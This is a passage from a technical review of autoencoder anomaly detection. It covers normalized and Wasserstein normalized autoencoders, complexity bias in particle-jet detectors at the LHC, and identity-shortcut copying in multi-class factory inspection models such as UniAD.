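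The low-error regions did not appear in every run. They depended on the choice of normal digits and on the random seed that set the starting weights, and in some runs a region disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. Bouman and Heskes do not report how often this happened. A map with no such region is therefore little evidence that the same design will have none when trained again, and stopping training a little earlier or later can create or remove one without visibly changing the error on normal digits.

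### Turning the reconstruction error into a probability

The normalized autoencoder adds what ordinary training lacks, a penalty for low error in the wrong place. Yoon and colleagues treat the reconstruction error E(x) as an energy, a quantity that is low for probable inputs and high for improbable ones, and define a probability density from it:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)/T) / Ω

The temperature T is a positive number that sets how quickly the probability falls as the error grows. Ω is the total of exp(−E(x)/T) over all possible inputs, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Training maximizes the probability of the normal data, which is the same as minimizing the average over that data of

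−log p(x) = E(x)/T + log Ω

The first part is the ordinary training loss, divided by T. The second part depends on the error at every possible input. To see what it does, take its gradient with respect to the network's weights. The gradient of log Ω is the gradient of Ω divided by Ω, and differentiating the exponential brings down a factor of −∇E(x)/T:

∇ log Ω = −(1/T) × [average of ∇E(x′) over inputs x′ drawn from p]

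The full gradient is therefore

(1/T) × [average of ∇E over the normal data − average of ∇E over inputs drawn from p]

Each step of gradient descent lowers the error on normal data and raises it on inputs drawn from p, called negative samples. An outlier with a low error has a high probability under p, so it tends to appear among the negative samples, and training raises its error. The two averages in the gradient cancel when p matches the distribution of the normal data.

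An example with only four possible inputs shows the effect. A and B are normal and equally common. C is an outlier that the network reconstructs as well as the normal inputs, and D is an outlier that it reconstructs badly. T is 1.

| Input | Error | Share of normal data | Probability under p | Next training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.333 | lowers the error, with weight 0.167 |
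| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.333 | lowers the error, with weight 0.167 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0.333 | raises the error, with weight 0.333 |
| D | 5 | 0 | 0.002 | raises the error, with weight 0.002 |

Ordinary training would give A and B a weight of 0.5 each and ignore C and D. The normalized version concentrates on C, the outlier that the detector would miss. After training, log p(x) equals −E(x)/T minus a constant, so ranking inputs from lowest to highest error also ranks them from most to least probable. The detector can therefore still use the reconstruction error with a threshold.

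The definition also requires Ω to be finite, which rules out the unbounded zero-error regions of a linear autoencoder. Yoon and colleagues show that when a linear network has a bottleneck at least as wide as its input and the same weights in encoder and decoder, the best normalized solution is a Gaussian distribution with the covariance of the data. If the two thermometers' readings each have a variance of 1 and nearly always agree, then with T = 1 the summed error at (r, r) becomes r²/2. A normal reading of (2, 2) scores 2, and the fire at (100, 100) scores 5,000. However, the network no longer reconstructs normal readings perfectly.

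### Finding the negative samples

For images, nobody can list every possible input, so the method has to draw samples from p. Yoon and colleagues use a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each step depends only on the current point. Each step changes the image slightly in the direction that lowers its reconstruction error and adds a little noise:

next x = x − λ∇E(x)/T + σ × noise

λ sets the step size, σ sets the noise size, and the gradient is with respect to the image, not the weights. A chain that runs long enough samples images approximately from p. Running chains that long at every training step would take too much time, so in practice they are short, and their starting points determine which low-error regions they reach.

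A common choice, contrastive divergence, starts each chain at a training image. Short chains stay close to the data and never reach distant blind spots. When Yoon and colleagues tried this on eight clusters of points in the plane, a false low-error region remained in the middle. Another choice, persistent contrastive divergence, continues each chain from where the last one ended. The chains tend to gather in the same few regions, and the estimated density swings back and forth. Restarting some chains from random noise keeps them apart, but the estimated density was still poor in the eight-cluster test.

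Yoon and colleagues instead start the chains on the decoder's own outputs, because images the autoencoder reconstructs well tend to lie near them. A first chain of 10 steps searches the latent space for codes whose decoded images have low reconstruction error. The decoder turns the final code into an image, and a second chain of 50 steps adjusts the image itself. The first chain does the same job as Bouman and Heskes's grid, but it also works in latent spaces with many dimensions and runs throughout training.

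On MNIST, the whole improvement came from the choice of starting point. With one digit left out of training, chains started on the decoder's outputs gave a mean AUC of 0.955. Chains started at training images gave 0.679 and continued chains gave 0.682, about the same as the plain autoencoder's 0.677.

The method also worked on small colour photographs. Yoon and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles. The AUC rose from 0.006 with the plain autoencoder to 0.963 when the outliers were uniform grey images, and from 0.175 to 0.920 when they were photographs of house numbers. The method detected clothing images less well, raising the AUC from 0.650 to 0.819.

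Training can fail in several other ways, which Yoon and colleagues measured with the 9 left out:

- Without ordinary training beforehand, the AUC was only 0.552. With 50 passes of ordinary training first, it was 0.945.
- Without the chain in the latent space, it was 0.839, compared with 0.957 for the standard settings.
- With an unbounded latent space in place of the surface of a sphere, it was 0.662.

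The term that raises the error on negative samples can also push those errors up without limit, so Yoon and colleagues add a penalty on their squared size. The chains make training slow, at about ten minutes for each pass through MNIST on a single graphics processor. Scoring a new image costs no more than with an ordinary autoencoder. (The CMS Collaboration uses a Wasserstein variant of the method for particle jets.)

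Even successful training raises the network's error only where the chains found it to be low. Yoon and colleagues tested natural and synthetic outliers, but not images that an attacker had optimized against the finished network. They also tuned the settings on a separate set of outliers, which helps only if those outliers resemble the anomalies that later occur.

### Restricting the codes or scoring them

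Gong and colleagues proposed a different remedy in 2019, the memory-augmented autoencoder. It stores prototypes of normal data, and the decoder works from these instead of directly from the input's own code. An unfamiliar image should then come back looking like a normal one, with a large reconstruction error. But normal images also lose detail. Yoon and colleagues note that the network generalizes less well to new normal inputs, and Bouman and Heskes describe a severe loss of reconstruction ability and more complicated training.

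Yamaç and colleagues compared anomaly detectors on CIFAR-10, using one class at a time as the normal data. The memory-augmented autoencoder had a mean AUC of 0.585, about the same as the 0.583 of a variational autoencoder (a network that encodes each input as a range of codes and keeps those ranges close to a standard distribution). The best earlier method in the comparison reached 0.696.

Yoon and colleagues could not test the memory-augmented network on digits because its training code was not available. They tested the VQ-VAE instead, which is similar in that it allows only a finite list of codes. The table gives the mean AUC over all ten digits and the results for the four hardest.

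| Detector | Mean | 1 left out | 4 left out | 7 left out | 9 left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.677 | 0.131 | 0.661 | 0.542 | 0.537 |
| Finite list of codes (VQ-VAE) | 0.736 | 0.272 | 0.673 | 0.643 | 0.596 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.839 | 0.391 | 0.860 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Density of codes (DAGMM) | 0.423 | 0.304 | 0.444 | 0.349 | 0.420 |
| Normalized autoencoder | 0.955 | 0.919 | 0.949 | 0.975 | 0.934 |

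Restricting the codes to a finite list helped only a little, and a 1 still had a lower reconstruction error than most normal digits. DAGMM leaves the codes unrestricted and scores them, assuming that anomalies fall where normal codes are sparse. It did worse than guessing here. Trouble in training may be part of the reason, since Yoon and colleagues could not get DAGMM to detect random noise reliably when they trained it on CIFAR-10.

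Distance in the latent space gave better results in a simpler setting. In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) trained a separate autoencoder on each digit and treated the other nine as anomalies. The autoencoder trained on 0, with 16 units in the bottleneck, reconstructed some examples of other digits better than at least 48 percent of the test 0s. They suspected that such images lie near the surface formed by the decoder's outputs, but that their codes are far from those of the training data.

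They therefore measured how far a code z lies from the mean μ of the training codes:

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training codes. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts in standard deviations and allows for correlations. If the first number in the code normally varies by 1 and the second, independently, by 0.1, a shift of 1 in the second number counts ten times as much as the same shift in the first. The final score adds this distance to the reconstruction error, after dividing each by its standard deviation on a separate set of normal digits so that neither dominates. With 5 as the normal digit, the AUCs were:

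| Bottleneck units | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 | 798 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error alone | 0.920 | 0.855 | 0.807 | 0.732 | 0.751 | 0.731 |
| Error plus distance | 0.802 | 0.911 | 0.944 | 0.885 | 0.755 | 0.635 |

Adding the distance helped most at medium widths. With 16, 32 or 64 units, the combined score was better for every normal digit except 1, for which both scores had an AUC of about 0.998. With two units, adding the distance lowered the AUC for 5 by 0.118, and with 798 units it lowered the AUC for most digits. The best width also depends on the score, so someone who chose two units because the plain error worked best there would have made the detector worse by adding the distance.

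Each of these networks had only one normal digit, and Denouden and colleagues leave the case of several normal classes to future work. A single mean represents several classes poorly, as the codes of the plane network showed. With 0s and 1s as the normal digits, the mean would lie roughly where Bouman and Heskes found their mixed image, so that image would count as more normal than a typical 0 or 1. A separate mean for each class would avoid this but would require labels or a reliable way to find the groups.

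### Pushing reconstructions away from altered inputs

The Push and Pull loss of Yamaç and colleagues instead changes what the network learns to rebuild. For a normal image s, they make an altered version s′ and let ŝ be the network's reconstruction of s′. With d as the distance between two images, the loss is

d(ŝ, s) + max(0, α × d(s′, s) − d(ŝ, s′))

The first part is the pull and the second is the push, as in the example with two axes. The push margin is α times the size of the alteration. With α = 0, only the pull remains, and the network becomes a denoising autoencoder, an older design that learns to remove noise.

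Yamaç and colleagues tried this on the test with 4, 5 and 7 as normal digits, adding changes to the network of Bouman and Heskes one at a time:

| Network | AUC |
|---|---|
| Two-unit bottleneck | 0.866 |
| Nine-unit bottleneck | 0.893 |
| Nine units, denoising | 0.895 |
| Nine units, Push and Pull | 0.897 |
| Nine units, Push and Pull, second stage | 0.909 |
| The same with a sparsity penalty | 0.928 |
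| The same with masking as well | 0.929 |

Much of the gain came from widening the bottleneck. Push and Pull alone added 0.004, within the variation between random seeds. The larger improvement came from a second stage. After training the first autoencoder, Yamaç and colleagues freeze it and train another on its codes, again with Push and Pull. The score is still the difference between the original image and the final reconstruction. A second stage trained only to rebuild the codes made no difference, because it could learn to copy them.

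The second stage helps detect anomalies that the first reconstructs too well. When the normal digits were 0, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9, the first stage reconstructed a 1 almost unchanged, and adding the second raised the AUC from 0.722 to 0.816. When the normal digits were 1, 2, 5, 7 and 8, adding the second stage raised the AUC only from 0.921 to 0.922. The second stage doesn't help when the first has removed an image's unusual features, because the image's code already looks normal when it reaches the second stage.

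To see which anomalies each stage exposed, Yamaç and colleagues measured the final image error and how much the second stage changed the code in the network trained on digits 4, 5 and 7. They set thresholds on these measurements so that the two tests together flagged about 5 percent of normal digits.

| Anomalous digit | Flagged by image error | Flagged by change in code | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
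| 0 | 95.2% | 32.5% | 4.2% |
| 1 | 12.3% | 57.6% | 39.6% |
| 2 | 96.5% | 44.4% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 82.7% | 12.9% | 16.5% |
| 6 | 58.1% | 38.8% | 36.4% |
| 8 | 87.6% | 12.4% | 11.7% |
| 9 | 10.1% | 4.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the 1s that the detector caught were detectable only in the code, where the second stage often turned them into something like a 7. The detector missed nearly all the 9s, probably because many 9s are already close to a normal 4 or 7. The method aims to remove mixtures of normal classes from the network's outputs, which cannot help with an anomaly that lies near a single normal class. The normalized autoencoder reached an AUC of 0.934 on 9s, but with the other nine digits as the normal data, and Yamaç and colleagues did not include it in their digit test.

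The altered inputs do not have to match the anomalies exactly. Yamaç and colleagues trained another network on high-quality photographs, with blur, sensor noise, resampling and compression as the alterations, and tested it on damage that included rain and underwater colour casts, neither of which appeared in training. The AUC rose from 0.440 with a plain autoencoder to 0.946 for rain, and from 0.295 to 0.967 for underwater images. Both kinds of damage affect much of the picture, as the training alterations do, so the result may not extend to small local flaws. For this reason, methods for factory inspection often train on synthetic defects.

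## Particle-jet autoencoders that miss simpler or similar jets

When two protons collide at the Large Hadron Collider, quarks and gluons fly out, and each turns into a narrow cone of particles called a jet. Most jets come from light quarks and gluons and are called QCD jets, after quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force between quarks. An undiscovered particle could also produce jets, perhaps with an unusual shape. Physicists can simulate a proposed particle and train a classifier on its jets, but the classifier reliably finds only that particle, and there are too many possible particles to simulate them all. An autoencoder needs only known jets for training. If it works as intended, it flags a new particle's jets without anyone guessing what the particle is.

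### The same test in both directions

Jets from fast-moving top quarks are a good test case for anomaly detectors. A top quark often decays into three lighter quarks, and at high speed their three sprays of particles merge into one jet with three prongs. In *Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics*, Finke, Krämer and colleagues (2021) trained an autoencoder on 100,000 simulated QCD jets and tested whether it flagged top jets. They then trained on top jets and tested on QCD jets. A detector that makes no assumption about the anomaly should flag the unfamiliar jets in both tests.

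Each jet was a 40 × 40 pixel image, and each pixel's brightness was the share of the jet's momentum that landed there. The autoencoder's bottleneck had 32 units. The AUC was 0.912 for finding top jets among QCD jets, but only 0.365 for finding QCD jets among top jets, which is worse than guessing.

The cause is complexity bias, the tendency of an autoencoder to give simpler inputs a lower error regardless of its training data. A QCD jet usually has a few very bright pixels at the centre, while a top jet spreads its momentum over more pixels. Finke and colleagues tracked the reconstruction of a top jet during training. After about 100 passes through the data, the network reproduced the four brightest pixels well but failed to reproduce most of the others, and longer training changed little.

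Suppose a network reproduces a jet's four brightest pixels exactly and returns zero for the rest. A simple, QCD-like jet with brightnesses of 0.7, 0.2, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 has a summed squared error of 0.02², or 0.0004. A top-like jet with brightnesses of 0.2, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05 has an error of 0.0325, about 80 times as much. The QCD-like jet has the lower error whichever kind of jet the network was trained on.

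Training on top jets lowered the error on top jets and raised it on QCD jets, but QCD jets still had the lower error, even among images with the same number of lit pixels. The network trained on QCD jets therefore detected top jets largely by luck, because the anomaly happened to be the more complex kind of jet. Finke and colleagues conclude that a poor autoencoder can be a good detector when its bias makes anomalies harder to reconstruct.

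Adding the two AUCs separates the bias from what the network learned about its training data. A score that did not depend on the training data would rank every pair of jets the same way in both tests, so its two AUCs would sum to 1. Any excess over 1, here 0.28, comes from training. Finke and colleagues use the same quantity, defined as the area between two curves, and recommend running the reversed test on any detector meant to be model-independent.

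### Brighter pixels and a blurred loss

Finke and colleagues tried two remedies. The first changes the images so that dim pixels count for more. Taking the square root of each brightness, for example, reduces an 81:1 contrast between two pixels to 9:1. They also tried the fourth root, a logarithm, and an extreme version that gives every lit pixel the same brightness. After each change, they rescaled the image so that its pixels again summed to 1.

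The second remedy changes the loss. Mean squared error penalizes small displacements severely. If an image has a single pixel of brightness 1 and the network puts it one position to the side, the summed error is 2, while a blank output gives 1. Finke and colleagues therefore blurred both the image and its reconstruction before comparing them, so that a slightly displaced pixel gives a smaller error than a blank output. The table gives the average AUC of four networks for each combination.

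| Pixel brightness | Finding top jets, standard loss | Finding QCD jets, standard loss | Finding top jets, blurred loss | Finding QCD jets, blurred loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.912 | 0.365 | 0.928 | 0.486 |
| Square root | 0.919 | 0.566 | 0.897 | 0.623 |
| Logarithm | 0.840 | 0.662 | 0.671 | 0.653 |
| Fourth root | 0.744 | 0.686 | 0.589 | 0.676 |
| All lit pixels equal | 0.404 | 0.704 | 0.368 | 0.696 |

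The square root with the blurred loss has the largest excess over 1, at 0.52, and works in both directions, though it does not find QCD jets well. Further down the table, the bias reverses. If an image has N equally bright lit pixels, each has a brightness of 1/N, and a blank reconstruction has a summed squared error of N × (1/N)² = 1/N. The error is 0.05 for 20 lit pixels and 0.02 for 50, so simple jets now have the larger error. The detector then finds QCD jets because they have fewer lit pixels, which is as bad a reason as the one for which it previously found top jets.

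Finke and colleagues checked this by ranking jets purely by how few lit pixels they had. None of the networks trained on top jets with the standard loss identified QCD jets better than this ranking, and those trained on altered images with the blurred loss performed very close to it. The researchers describe the remedies as first steps and say that a truly model-independent autoencoder for jets did not yet exist.

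### The normalized autoencoder on the two-way test

The normalized autoencoder should reduce complexity bias, because its training also raises the error on inputs that the network reconstructs well but that are missing from the data. Dillon, Favaro and colleagues (2023), in *A Normalized Autoencoder for LHC Triggers*, tested this on the same collection of top and QCD jets, after blurring each image slightly. Their network compressed each jet to a point on a sphere. They trained it in the ordinary way before switching to the normalized loss.

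| Training | AUC, finding top jets | False alarms at 20% of top jets caught | AUC, finding QCD jets | False alarms at 20% of QCD jets caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.875 | 1 in 68 | 0.579 | 1 in 12 |
| Normalized | 0.91 | 1 in 80 | 0.89 | 1 in 350 |

The sum of the two AUCs, minus 1, rose from 0.45 to 0.80. Almost all of the gain came in the direction where the plain network had failed, and performance in the other direction did not drop. Some QCD jets still had errors typical of top jets. The plain network was also better at finding QCD jets than the one Finke and colleagues had trained (0.579 against 0.365), so the blurring or the different design had probably already removed part of the bias.

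Training on top jets was less stable. The Markov chains that supply the negative samples sometimes collapsed: their errors grew without limit and the sampled images degenerated. Dillon and colleagues trained for 50 passes or until a collapse, then kept the version whose loss was closest to zero while the errors were stable, a rule that needs no examples of the anomaly.

Normalization also makes the detector depend on how physicists prepare the data, because transforming a quantity changes its probability density. If a quantity x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its square root y has the density 2y. Values near zero are then improbable, and a density-based detector would flag them even though the jets are the same. Dillon and colleagues met this problem when they trained on QCD jets and looked for two kinds of jet from hypothetical dark matter, one mostly sparser than QCD jets and the other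 with additional prongs. Raising pixel brightness to a power of 0.2 or less gave an AUC above 0.72 for the sparse kind. A power of 0.5 hardly separated the sparse kind from QCD jets but helped with the other kind at low false-alarm rates. They chose 0.2 as a compromise, but someone searching for an unknown particle would have no way to check that choice.

### Jets that resemble the training data

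Complexity bias explains why autoencoders miss anomalies that are simpler than the normal data. The CMS Collaboration studied anomalies that resemble the normal data. In some theories, dark matter consists of particles made of "dark quarks", which have a strong force of their own. A dark quark would produce a spray of dark particles, some of which decay into ordinary particles while the rest escape undetected. Physicists call the result a semivisible jet. Its appearance depends on several unknown quantities, including the share of dark particles that escape, so simulating every version is impractical.

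Earlier work had shown that autoencoders can separate semivisible jets from QCD jets. The CMS Collaboration made the task harder by using collisions that produce a top quark and its antiparticle as the normal data. Of the known jets, those from top quarks are the most like semivisible jets, because they have several prongs and can contain neutrinos, which escape the detector like the invisible part of a semivisible jet. The sample also includes jets from W bosons, light quarks and gluons, so the network has to reconstruct several kinds of normal jet.

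The sample had 47,000 simulated jets, with 70 percent used for training, 15 percent for monitoring the training and 15 percent for the final test. Eight numbers described each jet: the length and width of its elliptical outline, the mass of its core, the spread of momentum among its particles, two measures of how well two or three prongs describe it, and two measures of how its energy is distributed. The autoencoder's hidden layers had 10, 10, 6, 10 and 10 units, and the network had 534 adjustable parameters.

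As training began, the AUC for semivisible jets rose, which is how an autoencoder detector is supposed to behave. But while the error on top jets kept falling, the AUC turned round and dropped to about 0.5. By the time the network reconstructed normal jets best, it could not tell semivisible jets from them at all. Bottlenecks of five, four, three and two units gave the same result, so the six-unit bottleneck was not simply too wide. (Factory inspection has its own dispute over narrow bottlenecks.)

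*Unsupervised tagging of semivisible jets with normalized autoencoders in CMS* (Eble, 2024), a preliminary version of the study, reports results for ten networks of the same design, trained and evaluated on 20,000 simulated collisions that produced top quarks. The networks' average AUC ranged from 0.477 to 0.510 across eight versions of the semivisible jet. At the end of training, the semivisible jets had the same average error as the jets from the top-quark collisions.

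The early peak suggests that the network first learns what is typical of top jets and later learns relations among the features that hold for jets in general. The CMS Collaboration says only that requiring low error on normal jets is not enough to prevent low error on the others. Stopping training at the peak is not an option because finding the peak requires examples of semivisible jets, and choosing the stopping point that works best on one simulated signal makes the detector depend on that signal.

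### Why the normalized loss diverges or collapses

The normalized loss reduces to E₊ − E₋, the average error on training jets minus the average error on the negative samples. It is zero when the network has learned the distribution of the data, but it can also go below zero. Once E₊ is about as low as it can get, the only way to lower the loss further is to raise E₋.

In the CMS Collaboration's first attempt this happened after about 275 passes through the data. Both averages shot up together, since one set of weights determines both. Large errors have steep gradients, so the Markov chains took huge steps and ended at the boundaries of the region in which they were allowed to move. Training then raised the error at those boundaries, far from the blind spots that matter. Yoon and colleagues had contained the problem with a penalty on large errors, while the CMS Collaboration changed the loss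 to

log cosh(E₊ − E₋)

The function log cosh is zero when the two averages are equal and positive otherwise. Near zero it behaves like half the square of the difference, and further out it grows almost linearly. If E₊ is 5 and E₋ is 50, the old loss is −45, a very low value that training would favour, while the new loss is 44.3. The new loss removes the incentive to push E₋ upwards, and training no longer diverged.

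It still failed later in training. The AUC rose to a plateau at around 4,000 passes and then declined, although the two averages stayed equal and E₊ kept falling. The low-error region had grown to cover more than the normal jets, but comparing the averages could not reveal this because the average error was the same throughout the region.

In the earlier example with four possible inputs, the network reconstructs the outlier C as accurately as the normal inputs A and B. E₊ is 0.1, and the rarely sampled outlier D raises E₋ only to 0.112. The log-cosh loss is about 0.00007, which is practically perfect, even though the network assigns a third of its probability to C.

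The formula also suggests why training does not fix this. The slope of log cosh is the hyperbolic tangent, so each step equals the original normalized step multiplied by tanh(E₊ − E₋). In the example that factor is −0.012, so the step is about 1 percent of its original size and goes in the wrong direction, slightly lowering the error on C. The same weakness affects any rule that picks the version whose two averages are closest, as Dillon and colleagues' rule did. The CMS Collaboration tried stopping rules based on combinations of E₊ and E₋ and found none that showed when the decline began.

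### The Wasserstein distance as a warning and as a loss

A better check compares the jets themselves instead of their errors. Imagine the training jets and the negative samples as two heaps of earth in the eight-dimensional space of features. The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, counting the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels. For two batches of equal size, it is the average distance between partners when every training jet is paired with one sample in the cheapest possible way:

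W = minimum over all pairings of the average of ‖x − x′‖

In the four-input example, the data have half their weight on A and half on B, while the network puts a third on each of A, B and C. If C lies 4 units from both A and B, moving its third back to them gives a weight times distance of about 1.3. This figure clearly shows the blind spot that barely affected the log-cosh loss, and it would be larger if C were further away.

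In the CMS Collaboration's training run, the distance rose sharply at around 4,000 passes, just as the AUC began to fall. Training can therefore stop when the distance's rate of increase first exceeds a set threshold. Calculating this rate requires only normal jets and the network's own samples. With this rule and a slightly different log-cosh loss, Eble obtained average AUCs between 0.681 and 0.739 on the eight signals for which the plain autoencoder had scored about 0.5. The improvement is modest, since a detector with an AUC of 0.7 still misranks three in ten pairs of signal and normal jets. After the distance rose, Eble saw the AUC fall and then rise again, because the low-error region overlapped first more and then less with the signals. Stopping at the highest AUC would therefore have tuned the detector to those signals.

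The next step, the Wasserstein normalized autoencoder, minimizes the distance between the training jets and the samples directly. Neither set passes through the network when the distance is computed, so the weights affect it only through the Markov chain that generates the samples. Each step of the chain moves a sample down the slope of the reconstruction error, which depends on the weights. The CMS Collaboration tracks this dependence through all ten steps. Training can then adjust the weights to reshape the error so that the samples move closer to real jets, whereas the earlier loss raised the error wherever the samples were.

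Training with this loss did not diverge or collapse as it had earlier, and the distance on the monitoring jets was smallest when the AUC was highest. Across a grid of semivisible-jet models, the AUCs matched or exceeded those of any normalized autoencoder in the study. Retraining from different random starting weights changed them by less than 0.02. The network did equally well when every hidden layer was wider than the eight inputs, so it no longer needed a bottleneck to avoid copying its input.

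The CMS Collaboration also ran the two-way test, training the new network on semivisible jets and looking for top jets. It reports that plain autoencoders fail in this direction, but the new network flagged the top jets. The network's AUC was high at the very start of training, fell, and then rose again as it learned the details of its training data. The first peak came from the random starting weights, so a high AUC early in training can be an accident.

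### What the method costs and assumes

Calculating the distance takes about 90 percent of the time for each batch of 4,096 jets, and tracing the weights through the Markov chain takes another 7 percent. Training can be up to ten times slower than for a normalized autoencoder, depending on the batch size. The time per batch grew with the square of the batch size, so halving the batch would cut the calculation time to a quarter per batch and to half per pass through the data, but make the loss noisier. As with the normalized autoencoder, scoring is no slower.

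The method needs no signal examples during training, but the CMS Collaboration used them beforehand to choose the step size, noise and temperature of the Markov chain. It chose values that maximized the AUC between semivisible and top jets, using the log-cosh loss, while requiring that the samples match the training jets in every feature and that the Wasserstein distance be minimal. A much larger step size gave higher AUCs, but the samples no longer resembled real jets, and the CMS Collaboration rejected it because the gain depended on where those signals lay. The published results still come from settings chosen partly on the kind of signal used to test the method. A search for an unknown signal would have to rely on the two requirements alone.

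All the jets in the study were simulated. Training on recorded collisions would avoid errors in the simulation, but the recordings might contain the anomalies physicists are looking for. The CMS Collaboration suggests repeatedly discarding the jets with the largest reconstruction errors and retraining, but has not tested this. A signal whose features overlap with those of normal jets would still be hard to find, and semivisible jets look more like top jets as the share of escaping particles grows.

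The distance is also harder to use on inputs with many more dimensions. Even two batches from the same distribution have some distance between them, and this background level shrinks very slowly as the batches grow, roughly as n^(−1/d) for n points in d dimensions. With eight features, halving it takes 2⁸, or 256, times as many jets, and with the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit it would take 2⁷⁸⁴ times as many images. The CMS Collaboration proposes replacing the distance with the sliced Wasserstein distance, which averages the distances between one-dimensional projections of the two batches and whose convergence rate does not depend on the number of dimensions.

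## Factory inspection models that copy defects

The CMS network had to reconstruct several kinds of normal jet, and factory inspection poses the same difficulty on a larger scale. An inspection model trains only on images of good products and must then find scratches, dents or missing parts. Engineers have usually trained a separate model for each product, but a manufacturer with hundreds of product lines would have to store and update hundreds of models. Researchers therefore try to train one model on all the products, but such a model often reconstructs the defects too.

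### Benchmarks and scores

Three public image collections dominate this research. MVTec AD contains ten objects, such as bottles and screws, and five textures, such as leather and wood. VisA includes circuit boards, capsules and macaroni, and Real-IAD contains photographs of products taken from five angles. The table gives the collections' sizes as reported in *Collaborative Reconstruction and Repair for Multi-class Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

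| Benchmark | Product types | Good images for training | Good test images | Defective test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 15 | 3,629 | 467 | 1,258 |
| VisA | 12 | 8,659 | 962 | 1,200 |
| Real-IAD | 30 | 36,465 | 63,256 | 51,329 |

Most current detectors rebuild image features instead of pixels. A frozen network, pretrained on a large collection of photographs, turns each image into a grid of feature vectors, one per small patch, and the detector learns to rebuild this grid. The difference between the original and rebuilt vectors at each position gives an anomaly map, which the software enlarges to the size of the image so that every pixel has a score. The score of the whole image is usually the largest value in the map, because one defect is enough to reject a product.

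Researchers report one AUC for images and another for pixels, both as percentages, so 50 is chance. Because defective pixels are rare, a detector with a low false-alarm rate and a high pixel AUC can still raise more false alarms than correct ones. Average precision (AP) reflects this because it averages the share of alarms that are correct over all thresholds. On Real-IAD, the detector UniAD has a pixel AUC of 97.3 but a pixel AP of 21.1.

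Wang and colleagues also compute each score separately for every product type and then average the results, so the averages can't show whether a single threshold would work for all products.

### One model for fifteen products

You, Cui and colleagues introduced UniAD in *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (2022). Before building it, they trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a transformer, which uses attention to combine information from different positions, to rebuild features from all 15 MVTec AD products at once. In all three, the AUC peaked and then fell sharply while the training error became extremely small. When they turned the rebuilt features back into pictures, the defects were still there. They attribute this to the "identical shortcut", their name for the identity mapping.

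Training one model on many products seems to make the problem worse. When You and colleagues trained a separate fully connected network for each product, the AUC kept rising as the error fell. The single network for all products had a lower reconstruction error but detected defects much less well. Other kinds of detector also suffered. One that compares a trained student network with its teacher scored 99.0 on bottles when trained on bottles alone and 84.0 when trained on all 15 products. To explain this, You and colleagues propose that learning the joint distribution of many products is hard, while copying works equally well for all of them.

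Copying is easy for a fully connected layer. It computes y = xw + b, and if w is the identity matrix and b is zero, it returns any input unchanged. A convolutional layer can do the same. An attention layer with a learned query is more constrained:

y = softmax(q xᵀ / √C) x

Each row of x holds the features of one position, and C is the number of features per position. The query q also has one row per position, and its values stay fixed after training. The softmax turns the match between a query row and each position's features into weights that add up to 1, so the output at a position is a weighted average of input features.

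Suppose an image has two positions with normal features (10, 0) and (0, 10), and training has set the two query rows to the same values. Each row then matches its own position far better than the other position, and the layer reproduces the normal image almost exactly. If a defect changes the second position to (−10, 0), the second query row matches neither position, so the two get equal weight and the output is (0, 0), which gives a large error. But if a defect changes the second position to (5, 10), it matches the query as well as before, and the layer copies it almost exactly. The query prevents copying only when a defect removes the features it has learned to match, which may be why the transformer's AUC fell, though less than the others.

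UniAD adds three protections to the transformer:

- Layer-wise queries: an ordinary transformer decoder has a learned query only in its first layer, and UniAD puts one in every layer.
- Neighbour-masked attention: no position can use its own features or those of adjacent positions. In the example, the second position could no longer copy (5, 10) from itself, and in a real image the network would have to infer the patch from more distant ones.
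- Feature jittering: random noise disturbs the input features during training, and the network must return the clean ones, as in a denoising autoencoder.

UniAD, using one model for all 15 products, reached an image AUC of 96.5 and a pixel AUC of 96.8, while the next best method in the comparison reached 88.1 and 89.5. The query seems to matter most, since removing it from a transformer lowered image AUC by 18.1 points and pixel AUC by 13.4 points.

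*ShortcutBreaker* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests the other two protections on Real-IAD with a different network. Neighbour masking raised the image AUC from 88.7 to 90.4. Jittering raised it from 84.7 to 87.6 according to the paper's table, although the text describes a drop. These figures suggest that both protections help, but not how much each contributes to UniAD's own score.

### Whether a narrow bottleneck prevents copying

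Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, argue that blaming the identity mapping for reconstructed anomalies ignores the latent dimension, because an autoencoder with a narrow enough bottleneck cannot learn that mapping.

Let D be the width of the layer just before the bottleneck and d the width of the bottleneck. The network can copy every input only if the weight matrices into and out of the bottleneck multiply to the D-by-D identity matrix. This gives D² equations in 2Dd unknown weights. If d is less than D/2, the equations outnumber the unknowns, and Cai and colleagues conclude that no solution exists.

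The true limit on copying is stricter than counting equations suggests. A D-by-d matrix times a d-by-D matrix has rank at most d, while the identity matrix has rank D, so a full copy is impossible whenever the bottleneck is narrower than the layer before it. In the two-thermometer detector, D is 2 and d is 1, which gives four equations and four unknowns. The count allows a full copy, but the detector reconstructs (1, −1) as (0, 0). Tang and colleagues use the rank argument and extend it to nonlinear layers by applying it to the network's derivatives.

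Neither version of the argument shows whether a detector will reconstruct a particular anomaly. The same thermometer detector reproduces (100, 100) exactly. Cai and colleagues observe that autoencoders below their limit still reconstruct some abnormal regions, which they attribute to the network's ability to generalize. Much of the dispute is therefore about what counts as the identity mapping. Cai and colleagues mean a network that copies every possible input. The one-layer derivation by You and colleagues concerns that case, but their experiments show only that a network reproduces the defects in the test set.

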